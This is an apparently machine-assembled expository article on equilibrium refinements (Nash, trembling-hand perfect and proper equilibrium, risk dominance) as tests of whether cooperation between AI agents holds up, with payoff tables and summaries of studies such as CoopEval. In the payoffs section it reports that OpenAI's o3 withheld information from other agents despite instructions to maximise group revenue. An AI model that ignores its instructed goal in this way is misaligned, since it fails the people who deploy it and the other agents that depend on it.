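# Equilibrium refinements as tests of robust cooperation between AI systems

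## Games, equilibria and the disturbances that cooperation must survive

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. A game can have many Nash equilibria, and some do not survive even a slight disturbance. Starting with the economist Reinhard Selten in 1965, game theorists therefore developed refinements, which are conditions that discard some Nash equilibria as fragile or unreasonable. Many refinements use perturbations, which are small changes to the game or the players' behaviour, to test whether the equilibrium, or something close to it, remains.

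Selten and his successors mostly had rational people and firms in mind, but the mathematics assumes little about the players beyond their strategies and payoffs. AI systems now deal with one another too, for instance when agents working for different companies negotiate or share a computing budget. The same tests can therefore help show whether cooperation between AI systems would hold up. It is less clear how much they can show, because software failures only partly match the textbook perturbations.

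### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. Payoffs use a scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, on which a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher expected payoff (the average weighted by probability). For an AI agent, the payoff might represent the reward used in its training or the profit of the firm that runs it, and these can differ.

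In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy does better whatever the opponent does. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. No refinement can make cooperation an equilibrium when the game is played once, because refinements only remove equilibria and mutual cooperation isn't one.

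The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996), a survey of what makes an equilibrium convincing.

| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Play safe** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual safety are both strict Nash equilibria here, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone ends up worse off. Abandoning cooperation alone lowers a player's payoff from 9 to 7, and abandoning safety alone lowers it from 8 to 0. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) argues that the prisoner's dilemma sets individual rationality against mutual benefit, whereas in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do.

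Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, instead of a pure strategy, which picks one. If both players in the stag hunt cooperate with probability 4/5, cooperating earns 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and playing safe earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a third Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Many theorists have found it implausible that players deliberately randomise, and Hillas and Kohlberg describe another interpretation, in which the probabilities represent the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do. Literal randomisation is less implausible for language models, which often sample their output at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions.

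Players do not need to reason to reach an equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg's explanations of how one could arise include a non-binding agreement before play and natural selection among individuals programmed to play fixed strategies. The selection explanation seems to fit agents whose developers keep the versions that score well and drop the rest, while the agreement explanation fits agents that can communicate before play.

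### Repetition

Cooperation is more likely in the prisoner's dilemma when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each round the match continues with probability 0.9, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. A strategy is now a plan for the whole match. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, while always-defect defects in every round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) pits language models against thirteen fixed strategies, including these two.

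Two tit-for-tat players each score 3 a round, for an expected total of 30. Against tit-for-tat, always-defect scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With nine later rounds expected, its expected total is 14. The tit-for-tat player scores 0 in the first round and an expected 9 over the rest.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always-defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

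With only these two strategies available, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt in which mutual tit-for-tat and mutual always-defect are both strict equilibria. Skyrms makes the same kind of calculation with slightly different payoffs, a continuation probability of 0.6 and a retaliating strategy in place of tit-for-tat. On that view, repetition changes the problem of cooperation without solving it, since each player now needs to trust the other enough to risk the better equilibrium.

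Leaving a strategy out of the game can make an arrangement look more robust than it is. If always-cooperate is added to the two strategies here, mutual tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium but no longer a strict one, because always-cooperate also earns 30 against tit-for-tat. Always-cooperate is nonetheless weakly dominated by tit-for-tat, since it does as well against either cooperative strategy but gets 0 rather than 9 against always-defect.

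### Five kinds of disturbance

An AI agent may play an action it did not intend. Game theorists call such a mistake a tremble and assume it happens with small probability. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the program cannot parse a model's reply as a valid action after one retry, it records a defection. A tit-for-tat opponent then responds as it would to a deliberate defection. In most of the theory, a tremble can produce any action, but this fallback rule produces only defections.

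Payoffs can also change, or differ from what the analyst wrote down. An operator might reprice computing time, or a developer might add a penalty for slow answers. If the payoff for playing safe against a cooperator were 10 rather than 7, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The refinement literature mostly concerns much smaller changes.

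Training can change an agent's strategy without changing the payoffs. When a developer fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose or replaces it with a successor, the other agent has a partner that behaves differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation varies across model generations as well as providers, so a routine upgrade may in effect replace one player with another.

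When newcomers arrive, the existing agents keep their strategies and the newcomers bring different ones. Whether cooperation survives depends partly on how well the newcomers do against the existing agents and how many arrive at once. Biologists developed the theory of such invasions for animal populations, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the evolutionary approach to language-model agents from several providers.

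An agent can also be sure of its own payoffs but unsure which model it faces, what instructions that model has, or what that model believes about it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) varies this kind of knowledge. Small open models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, play either a fixed partner or a shuffled one, and those in the shuffled condition are warned that the opponent will change across rounds. The shuffled opponent also has no memory, so the comparison changes two things at once, but it shows how a designer can alter what an agent knows about its partner without changing the payoffs.

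Different tests address these disturbances. Trembling-hand perfection requires each strategy to remain a best response under some pattern of rare mistakes. Proper equilibrium also requires mistakes that lower a player's payoff more to be much rarer than those that lower it less. Strategic stability, in the game-theoretic rather than the nuclear deterrence sense, describes sets of equilibria that persist in every slightly perturbed game. The index is an integer attached to an equilibrium, or to a connected set of equilibria, that helps to show whether it persists when payoffs shift. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, outperforms any rare alternative, and its invasion barrier is the largest share of newcomers against which it still does so.

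| Disturbance | Example among AI systems | Tests that address it | Does a strict equilibrium pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken actions | An unreadable reply counts as a defection | Trembling-hand perfection, proper equilibrium | Yes, if mistakes are rare enough |
| Changed payoffs | An operator alters prices or penalties | Strategic stability, the index | Yes, if the change is small enough |
| Changed strategies after training | A developer fine-tunes or replaces a model | The index, evolutionary stability | Yes for small shifts; large jumps lie outside the tests |
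| Newcomers | Another developer's agents join | Evolutionary stability, invasion barrier | Yes in symmetric games, while newcomers are few |
| Doubts about the other side | An agent does not know which model it faces | Robustness to incomplete information, risk dominance | Not always |

Strict equilibria do well on most of this list because the best action beats every alternative by a fixed amount, and a small enough disturbance cannot close that gap. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Equilibrium Refinements*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that every strict equilibrium is perfect and proper, and that it withstands all small trembles, not just a convenient pattern of them. Strict equilibria also withstand every sufficiently small change in payoffs.

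Even a very small doubt about a partner's payoffs can rule out cooperation. Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, rework an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two players exchange automatic confirmations. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, the exchange stops at the first loss, and each player knows only how many messages it has received. Suppose the first player has an overriding reason to play safe at exactly one count. A second player whose count is next to that number cannot tell whether its last message got lost or the reply did. It therefore puts the chance that the first player is at that count at roughly one half, and plays safe. The first player, at neighbouring counts, must then allow for a second player that plays safe, so it plays safe too. The same reasoning extends to every count. However improbable the exceptional case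 is, the only equilibrium has everyone playing safe, including players who are certain that their partner's payoffs are normal.

The payoffs in that example differ from those of the 9, 8, 7, 0 stag hunt, but the argument carries over because in the stag hunt a doubt of more than one in five is enough to make playing safe the better choice. More generally, Kajii and Morris report that almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one equilibrium that is robust to all such doubts. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant one. When payoffs are symmetric, this is the equilibrium whose strategy is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent in the stag hunt, playing safe averages 7.5 and cooperating averages 4.5, so cooperation fails this test.

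The test covers every pattern of doubt, even contrived ones, so how much weight to put on the failure depends on which doubts are realistic. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet identified a condition under which strict equilibria do survive. With probability close to one, everyone must be nearly certain that the payoffs are the normal ones, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain of this, and so on. A public record of the terms might bring AI agents close to that condition, but private confirmations like those in Rubinstein's example may not, however many arrive.

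### Refining equilibria and selecting one

Refinement concerns whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing, which in van Damme's (1994) usage means that no player has an incentive to deviate once someone has recommended it to them. Selten saw that a Nash equilibrium need not be self-enforcing. Suppose one agent can stop, which gives it 2 and a second agent 5, or pass the move to the second agent. The second agent then chooses between an outcome worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to itself, and one worth 0 to both. In one Nash equilibrium, the second agent threatens to choose the outcome worth 0, so the first agent stops. But if the first agent passed, the second would have no reason to carry out the threat, because it would get 1 from the other outcome.

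Govindan and Wilson, in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, describe two groups of refinements. One requires rational play at each stage of the game. The other perturbs the game so that every contingency occurs with positive probability, which also excludes weakly dominated strategies. Either approach removes the empty threat, because if the first agent sometimes passes by mistake, carrying out the threat lowers the second agent's payoff by 1.

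Selection is about which equilibrium the players will actually reach. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish this from whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing, using a game that pays both players 10 if they coordinate on one action, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. They are willing to concede that the equilibrium worth 1 each is unintuitive, but maintain that it is self-enforcing. In the stag hunt, cooperation and playing safe both pass the tests based on trembles and small payoff changes. An assessor can conclude from a pass that agents already cooperating have reason to continue, but not whether agents will start cooperating. The distinction is less sharp for robustness to doubts, which in two-by-two games nearly always leaves a single equilibrium and so also selects one.

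Human subjects mostly settle on the safe equilibrium when they cannot communicate. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 people at the University of Manchester played stag hunts for ten rounds, with a new opponent each round. In one version of the game, the safe action pays the same whatever the opponent does. Pairs in this version reached the better equilibrium 2% of the time without communication and 70% when both players could first announce their intentions. In the other version, a player who plays safe earns more if the opponent cooperates, and announcements raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%.

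The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that a promise to cooperate carries no information if even a player who plans to play safe wants the other to cooperate, because honest and dishonest players will then both make the promise. The subjects' behaviour fits that argument fairly well, though announcements still had some effect. After both players had promised to cooperate, they kept the promise in more than 96% of choices where the safe action paid a fixed amount, but in fewer than half where they had a motive to mislead.

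In the stag hunt of Hillas and Kohlberg, a player who plans to play safe has no motive to falsely promise cooperation, because it earns 8 if the partner plays safe and only 7 if the partner cooperates. Swapping the 7 and the 8 creates that motive but leaves the strict equilibria unchanged. For AI agents that can message each other before acting, the value of a promise may depend on a payoff difference this small.

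## Describing the game and making cooperation an equilibrium

An assessor has to describe a game before testing its equilibria, and there are more ways to do this for AI systems than for people or firms. The player could be a model, its developer, the user who instructs it, or each running copy. The assessor has just as much choice in defining strategies and payoffs, and whether a behaviour passes the test can depend on how the game is described.

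### Players

Suppose two copies of one model, working for different customers, meet in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each copy is a separate player, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the copies always choose alike, the only possible outcomes are 3 each from cooperating and 1 each from defecting. A developer that sets one policy for both copies faces the same choice and is in effect the only player.

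Most pairs of agents fall somewhere in between. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) defines an equilibrium for such cases. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players settle on the best result they can get by acting alike. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation survives if b is at least 2/3, because shifting a little probability towards defection gains a player 2 per unit shifted, while a matching shift by its partner loses it 3 per unit.

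Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection however similar the partner is. Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with the switch complete by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when told it came from coin tosses or die rolls. Before treating two agents as one player, an assessor therefore needs evidence that they really do change together, not just that they believe they are alike.

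Treating the user rather than the agent as the player can also reverse the conclusion about a game. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the game that agents play from the game between the people they act for. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and each gets 3.

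Now suppose the first passenger has the opposite taste, and values the coast road at 6 and the motorway at 2. They get −1 on the crowded motorway and would get 6 on the coast road. Both cars taking the motorway is a strict equilibrium of the cars' game, but the passenger has good reason to change their car's instructions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) models this second game, in which the players are users and their strategies are the parameters they give to their learning agents. Reporting one's true parameters need not be an equilibrium, so an assessor who tests only the agents' game can miss a user's incentive to misinform their own agent.

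### Strategies

A strategy can be a single action or, in a repeated game, a rule such as tit-for-tat. But a rule should be listed as a strategy only if the agents are capable of having a reason to follow it. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict only the partner's next action and choose the best reply to it settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they defect, however long the match lasts. Agents that compare plans for the rest of the match can sustain cooperation, and Kang's simulations with the model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games support this. An assessor who lists tit-for-tat as a strategy for agents that look only one step ahead will approve an arrangement that those agents would abandon.

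A strategy can also be a program that other players can read, which makes more equilibria possible, as a later section explains. If a strategy is instead a model's full set of weights, the relevant alternative strategies are the other weights that training could plausibly produce, and a single change to the weights may alter the model's behaviour in many games at once.

### Payoffs

Training reward, the user's interests and the preferences implied by an agent's choices can all serve as payoffs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a setting in which the first two differ. Ten copies of a model complete tasks over twenty rounds, using pieces of information that other copies hold. Sending information costs nothing, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. If the payoff is group revenue, answering a request is strictly better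 than ignoring it. If the payoff is the agent's own revenue, answering and ignoring are equally good, so sharing can be an equilibrium but not a strict one.

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the achievable total, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The shortfall came largely from withholding. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, but when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The instructed payoff rules out withholding, while the other payoff allows it but doesn't predict it. An assessor who had used the instructions as the payoffs would have expected far more cooperation than there was.

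Inferring payoffs from a model's choices seems to avoid this problem, but the inferred payoffs may not match the model's behavior, even though the choices can be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Yet the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a gap in games, where models earned more for themselves than the preferences fitted to their elicited answers implied. The gap was clearest for Muse and Qwen in a public goods game, where the fitted preferences implied a fairly even split but the models' actual choices left their partners with little.

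A gap like that between an agent's answers and its play can change which action is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent's answers suggest that it values a point for its partner at 0.7 of a point for itself. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.5 and defecting 1.7, so cooperation is strictly dominant. If the agent's play reveals a weight of only 0.1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3.3 and defecting is worth 5, so the agent still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

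The best description of the game depends on what the assessor wants to know. It seems reasonable to ask who could change the behaviour independently and what would lead them to do it. For a fleet that its developer retrains every month, the player would be the developer, and the payoff would be whatever score it uses to pick the next version. For one negotiation between fixed models, the players would be the running agents, and the payoffs would be based on the goals they actually pursue.

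### Why the one-shot dilemma needs a different game

If the players are separate agents that choose independently and care only about their own points, defecting always earns more than cooperating. When the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p more. Mistakes by the partner, or doubts about it, change only p, so defection still leads by at least 1. Small changes to the payoffs cannot close that gap, and refinements cannot make cooperation an equilibrium because they only discard existing equilibria.

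Several familiar remedies leave players with an incentive to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists non-binding messages, letting one player commit first, and a third party that recommends actions. If one agent visibly commits to cooperating, for example, the other still gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Sourbut and colleagues say that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing one.

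Developers could instead train agents to care about each other's rewards. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this makes the setting more cooperative and not the agents, and that a designer who can set a vehicle's rewards still cannot set those of the people inside. Tewolde and colleagues add that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning work only if users and developers choose to apply them. They study four mechanisms that leave the agents' goals alone and change the interaction:

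- **Repetition** lets a player punish a partner in later rounds. Suppose both agents cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. A defection gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does not pay if the chance of another round is at least one half.
- **Reputation** gives each player a new partner every round, along with a record of that partner's past play, so the punishment comes from strangers.
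- **Mediation** lets players hand their move to a third party, which acts only for those who do.
- **Contracts** attach payments to actions. If a defector must pay its partner 3, exploiting a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, and the exploited cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Two defectors' payments cancel out. Once both have signed, cooperation is strictly dominant.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The outcome is supported in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs records that include the past play of a partner's earlier partners. Bad equilibria remain under all four mechanisms,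 including one in which everyone always defects and rejects any contract.

### The mediator game

Mediation gives the simplest example of this pair of equilibria. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) states that the mediator may replace the actions only of players that delegate, which makes delegation voluntary. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma know in advance that the mediator will cooperate for both if both delegate, and will defect for a player that delegates alone.

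| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating without delegating earns 3, 0 or 0, depending on the partner's choice, while defecting earns 5, 1 or 1. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating directly, so no rational player would cooperate directly. Removing that option leaves a game with two strategies.

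| | Delegate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both players delegating is a strict Nash equilibrium, because a player that switches to defecting alone lowers its payoff from 3 to 1. Both players defecting is also a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player that switches to delegating alone still gets 1. Delegating never does worse than defecting and does better if the partner delegates, so defecting is weakly dominated. The next section uses rare mistakes to distinguish the two equilibria, and a later section adds a fee for delegating.

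The mediator's plan makes cooperation an equilibrium only because it is conditional. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a defector could take 5 from a delegator. Ivanov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a mediator alongside the agents. When the mediator was trained only to maximise total reward, agents could end up refusing to delegate or exploiting those who did, so the researchers added constraints to its training that take the agents' incentives into account. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that every symmetric game has a mediator that achieves the best total payoff and makes delegating an equilibrium. All of this assumes that the mediator does what it announced, and the section on adversaries discusses how attackers could target that assumption.

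Contracts produce much the same payoff table. Each player can expect 3 if both sign, and 1, the payoff from mutual defection, if either refuses. Cooperation is strictly dominant once both have signed, but signing is only weakly dominant.

### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists under each mechanism, and they test how often language models reach it. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models played in every combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

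The prisoner's dilemma was one of four games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price wins a bonus at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

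In the repetition and reputation settings, the models were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8, and they saw records of the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract settings, each model proposed a design, the players voted on the proposals, and they then played the game under the winning design.

The payoff index below is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The cooperation rates for the prisoner's dilemma follow from the average payoffs, because in CoopEval's version cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. The last column shows the index after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gained a larger share of the population.

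| Mechanism | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff index, all four games | Index after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 77% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediation | 83% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 84% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

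With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that used them well. The simulation could only change the proportions of six existing models, so it provides little evidence about how the mechanisms would perform against an agent built to exploit them.

The models were fairly good at designing institutions. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was roughly 22% lower in the other two games. The proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The contracts were less successful in the trust game, where every model except Claude succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time. Voting made up for many of the bad designs,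 since one good proposal is enough if the players recognise it.

Some failures came after a good design had won. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate consistently, which largely explains why mediation trailed contracts before selection. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Repetition with a fixed partner worked much better than the two reputation mechanisms, in which partners changed every round. Cooperation among strangers requires players to treat a partner with a good record better than one with a bad record. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record benefited an agent very little. In the public goods game and the traveller's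 dilemma, the models other than Gemini also made uncooperative choices 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, so bad records built up early.

Giving players records about their partners' earlier partners lowered the index from 0.32 to 0.23, even though in theory players need this information to tell whether a past defection was exploitation or deserved punishment. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in the models' reasoning 58% of the time under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues also suggest that free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions.

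The result may be partly due to how the team built the reputation mechanism. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models saw raw histories but had no way to agree on a norm for judging those histories, whereas mediation and contracts included a proposal stage and a vote. A reputation system that labelled each agent's standing as good or bad might do better.

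## Rare mistakes: trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium

In the mediator game, mutual defection is an equilibrium only because a player whose partner defects gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. Even a tiny chance that the partner delegates by mistake would break this tie in favor of delegating. Trembling-hand perfection tests whether an equilibrium survives such rare mistakes.

### Selten's perturbed game

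Selten first used the word "perfect" in 1965, for what game theorists now call subgame perfection. It removes empty threats, but it adds nothing in the mediator game, where both players choose at once and no smaller game lies inside the larger one. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten called his earlier use of the word premature and proposed a stronger definition. For a payoff table, it works as follows:

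1. Give every strategy of every player a small minimum probability, so that nobody can avoid a strategy entirely, however bad it is.
2. Keep the payoffs and find a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game, which is called the perturbed game. Each player now puts only the minimum probability on any strategy that is not a best reply.
3. Lower the minimum probabilities towards zero and follow the equilibria of the perturbed games. If they approach some set of strategies, that set is a perfect equilibrium of the original game.

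An equivalent definition is often easier to use. A set of strategies σ is perfect if some sequence σ¹, σ², … converges to it and meets two conditions. Every member of the sequence gives every pure strategy positive probability, and each player's strategy in σ is a best reply to every member. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium.

van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes the story behind the mathematics. With a small probability, a player suffers from "momentary insanity", and some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action. The mechanism can pick any action, and one player's mistakes are independent of another's.

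### The verdict on the mediator game

Suppose both players in the mediator game intend to defect, but each delegates by mistake 1% of the time. Defecting earns 1 whatever the partner does, while delegating earns 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02. More generally, if the partner delegates with probability q, delegating earns 2q more than defecting. Since q is positive in every perturbed game, the only equilibrium has both players delegating as often as the game allows. As the probability of mistakes goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches mutual delegation, which is therefore the only perfect equilibrium. Adding direct cooperation back into the game doesn't change this result, because a player whose partner cooperates by mistake earns 5 by either delegating or defecting.

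An equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, so checking for perfection there doesn't require sequences. Delegating weakly dominates defecting, so mutual defection is not perfect. Delegating also weakly dominates defecting in the mediated prisoner's dilemma of Ivanov and colleagues, which has different payoffs, and signing a contract weakly dominates refusing it in the simple version described earlier. This dominance test fails with three or more players. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that checking for perfection is then computationally hard, even if all the players have identical payoffs.

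This verdict is stricter than some in the literature. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection is subgame perfect under all four of their mechanisms. It is also a sequential equilibrium of the mediator game. Sequential equilibrium, a concept from 1982, uses vanishing mistakes only to determine what players should believe at points they did not expect to reach.

The incentive behind this result can be very small. If the partner delegates by mistake once in a thousand games, delegating earns only 0.002 points more than defecting. An agent that ignores differences that small would have no reason to switch, and even a small fee for delegating would outweigh the gain.

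### The stag hunt

Both strict equilibria of the stag hunt pass. If a partner intends to cooperate but errs 1% of the time, cooperating earns 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, while playing safe earns 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 8 = 7.01. If the partner intends to play safe and errs equally often, playing safe earns 7.99, while cooperating earns 0.09. Every other strict equilibrium also passes, as noted earlier.

The third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 4/5, also passes. It already gives every strategy positive probability, so small minimum probabilities do not constrain either player. The test therefore eliminates none of the stag hunt's three equilibria.

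The repeated prisoner's dilemma with only tit-for-tat and always-defect is also a stag hunt, so mutual always-defect passes there. In these simple versions, mediation and contracts have an advantage over repetition because rare mistakes count against their bad equilibria. With repetition, a player who tries to cooperate among defectors takes a loss that a partner's occasional mistake does not make up for.

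### Mistakes in a plan and mistakes at each move

In a payoff table, a strategy is a single choice made at the start, so a tremble replaces the whole plan. For games with several moves, Selten let players tremble at each move separately, and the two versions can select different equilibria.

Suppose an agent can do the last step of a task itself or hand it to a partner. The agent gets 1 if whoever does the step does it correctly, and 0 otherwise. Keeping the step and doing it correctly guarantees 1, so it weakly dominates handing over, and the test with one tremble per plan excludes handing over. With a tremble at each move, handing over can be better. For example, if the agent slips on the last step 2% of the time and its partner 1%, keeping the step earns 0.98 on average and handing it over earns 0.99. Van Damme uses a game with this structure to show that an equilibrium can pass the test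 with a tremble at each move but fail the test with one tremble per plan.

In some games, no equilibrium passes both versions. Hillas and Kohlberg retell an example by the game theorist Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on what the right decision is and vote on who should make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for itself, a coin toss determines who decides. When trembles affect whole plans, both players should vote for themselves, since a player sure of its own choice gains nothing by relying on the other's. When trembles occur at each move, one player is at least as likely to slip as the other, and that player should vote for the other.

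Trembles at each move seem closer to how agents built on language models fail. Such an agent acts step by step and can get one tool call wrong in an otherwise sound plan. A tremble over the whole plan better describes an agent that starts with the wrong instructions.

Theorists have also disagreed about whether players should consider their own future slips. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, players guard against other players' mistakes but ignore their own. Mertens preferred this concept because it excludes weakly dominated plans. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object with a one-player game in which the player can take 1 immediately or move on to a choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection permits moving on, although any chance of a later slip makes that the worse option. In their refinement, players consider their own future slips but treat them as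 infinitely less likely than other players' slips. That would rule out the handover above, which was sensible because the agent was more error-prone than its partner. An assessor who has measured each agent's error rate would do better to use those rates than this assumption.

### Proper equilibrium

Perfection doesn't restrict which mistakes are common, so a disastrous mistake can be as likely as a harmless one. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, used a small game to show that an unreasonable equilibrium can therefore be perfect. Dán (2025) gives the payoffs in the lecture slides for *Computational Game Theory*. Doubling these payoffs and adding 1, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged, gives the two-strategy mediator game with one extra strategy. Here the extra strategy represents wrecking a system that both players use.

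| | Delegate | Defect | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | −17, −17 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −13, −13 |
| **Wreck** | −17, −17 | −13, −13 | −13, −13 |

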